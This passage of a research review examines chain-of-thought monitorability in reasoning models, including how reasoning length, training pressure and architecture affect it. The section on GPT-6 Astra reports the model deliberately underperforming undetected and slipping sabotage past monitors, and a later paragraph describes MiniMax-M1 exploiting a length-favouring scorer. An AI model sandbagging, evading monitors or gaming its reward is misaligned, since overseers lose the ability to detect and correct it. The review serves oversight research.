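Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, report similar correlations for Qwen3-4B. They applied four methods that shorten reasoning and four that extend it, and inserted misleading cues into multiple-choice questions. Longer average outputs were associated with more frequent mentions of the cue (correlation 0.63) and lower scores on a measure they call scheming (−0.63). They conclude that pushing a model towards shorter responses may make it less transparent.

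Most of the eight methods change the prompt or the way the model generates text, so they don't show what happens when training rewards brevity. For example, one leaves the thinking section empty and another has the model revise its own answer. The correlation of 0.63 also comes from very few data points. If each method contributes one, a correlation that strong would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

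The scheming measure also needs careful interpretation. It multiplies the rate at which cues change the answer by the rate at which the model fails to mention them, and neither rate measures intent. If cues change 20% of answers and the model mentions the cue in half of all responses, the measure is 10%. But the true share of silently influenced answers could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on how many of the changed answers come with a mention of the cue. Longer responses also followed the cue less often, so part of the drop in "scheming" comes from better resistance to cues rather than greater openness.

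Guan and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of training by tracking two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed mostly steady, except for a marked fall midway through the second run. It largely rose and fell with the number of thinking tokens. In its summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI stresses that two runs are only two data points and lists limits on reasoning length among possible future threats to monitorability. Neither run isolates the effect of a length penalty, because training changes a model's abilities and habits along with the length of its reasoning.

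The comparison across effort levels is still useful to someone deploying a model, because a smaller model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, although it takes more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also tested asking a model follow-up questions after its answer, such as whether it had relied on a hint, and showing the monitor both the new and the old chains of thought. This helped most at low effort, so a developer could keep the ordinary reasoning short and generate more text only when a response looked suspicious.

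### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

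OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to shorter reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's system card reports that Astra is significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. If shorter output were the only cause, the gap should mostly disappear when the two models write equally long responses, so shorter output alone is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out an effect of length pressure during training, because the losses in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment didn't follow absolute length either.

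Astra's architecture is another possible factor. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers several times. In principle, this lets a model do more steps in a row without writing anything down, so less of its hard reasoning has to appear in the text. The safety experts in Fortune's report feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

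### What developers disclose about their training

To explain why a model's reasoning has become less readable, an outsider needs to know what the training rewarded. Length penalties are only one possible cause. Training with a scoring model that reads the chain of thought can also lead the model to omit certain thoughts, even if the developer only wants better answers.

In late 2025, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI applied no direct pressure to the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but warned that pressure on the final answer can still affect the reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally applied direct pressure in some of its training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation outside OpenAI, explains that the problem affected graders,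 language models whose scores feed into the reward, in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. The reviewer examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish more about their training, but many of their reports don't specify which scoring networks read the model's reasoning. DeepSeek did specify this for DeepSeek-R1, as described earlier. MiniMax-M1's developers trained with a scoring network that favoured long outputs, and they had to recalibrate it as the model learned to exploit this. Without the correction, training would have rewarded longer text whether or not it contained more reasoning.

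Developers can affect how readable a model's reasoning is before reinforcement learning, when they choose examples of reasoning for it to imitate. Qwen3's developers removed examples that showed guesswork, contradicted their own answers or made no sense. DeepSeek removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters make the examples easier to read, but removing guesswork could also teach a model to present a guess as a reasoned conclusion. A developer who then adds a length penalty and finds less candid reasoning would have to separate the penalty's effect from the filter's.

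OpenAI has released some of its monitorability evaluations, with datasets and code, and has added results to its earlier reports on o3 and several GPT-5 models. Other developers can use the released evaluations to compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether training included a length penalty.
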